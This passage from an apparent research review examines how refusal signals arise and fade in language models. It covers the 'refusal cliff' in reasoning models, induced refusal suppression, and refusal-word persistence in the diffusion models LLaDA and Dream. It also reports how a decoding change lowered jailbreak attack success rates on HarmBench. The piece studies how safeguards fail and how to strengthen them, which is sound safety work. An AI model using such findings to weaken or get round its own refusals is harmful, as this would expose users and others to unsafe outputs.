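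Unlike the refusal cliff, Zhong and Li's suppression occurs across layers rather than from the reasoning to the closing tag, and it exists only because they induced it. It also doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal, since the cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions in Llama was only -0.18. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, identified attention heads whose output directly opposes their probe's refusal direction.

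*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results split by outcome, which the cliff paper lacks, for two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. Such a model starts with a reply that is all blanks, guesses a word for every blank at each step, and makes only some of the guesses final before the next step. The team checked whether a refusal word was ever the top guess in the first 16 positions, whether the model made it final there, and for how many consecutive steps the refusal signal stayed active.

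| Model and outcome | Refusal word appears as top guess | Model fixes it | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answer | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answer | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answer | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answer | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

At some point during the generation of nearly every unsafe answer, a refusal word was the leading candidate somewhere in the text. But the 98 and 96 percent figures probably overstate how close the models came to refusing. The list of refusal words for Dream includes "information", "really" and "important", which could also appear in a helpful answer. The team removed words that were common in replies to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming tasks, where such words may be rare.

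Their attempt to use the signal supports the same conclusion. They changed the decoding so that a model commits to a refusal word early if the signal is strong, lasts three steps and is stronger than the signs of compliance. On HarmBench requests with an added jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 40.5 to 34.0 percent in LLaDA and from 26.5 to 12.75 percent in Dream. Most of LLaDA's unsafe answers remained, so few of them can have contained a strong refusal signal that only needed to be preserved.

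The refusal signals in these diffusion models were also weaker and briefer before unsafe answers than before safe ones. By contrast, Yin and colleagues found that the plateau was about as high in unsafe models as in safe ones. But they compared different models, and the diffusion results are a good reason to check whether the plateau is also lower before harmful answers within a single model.

### Which models remain untested

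Yin and colleagues tested only open models, mostly small by current standards. Their detailed results on attention heads and retraining come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model whose size they give, QwQ, has 32 billion. Ri and colleagues' U-shaped curves also come from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they list the focus on moderately sized open models as a limitation of their study. They also cite earlier work suggesting that larger models aren't automatically more reliable at refusing.

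Access explains only part of this gap, since DeepSeek-R1 has open weights but isn't among the ten models. Its traces trained the much smaller distilled models, so testing it would show whether they picked up the cliff from R1 or developed it during distillation. Even within that family, results from one model may not apply to another, since onset refusal collapse ranged from 20 to 189 percent across three of the distilled models.

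No one appears to have published a test of the cliff in the leading closed models of 2026. The probe needs a model's internal vectors, which outside researchers normally can't see, so the developers would have to run it or give evaluators access. Cutting traces short and counting refusals wouldn't require the vectors, but outsiders would still need to see the full trace and control where it ends.
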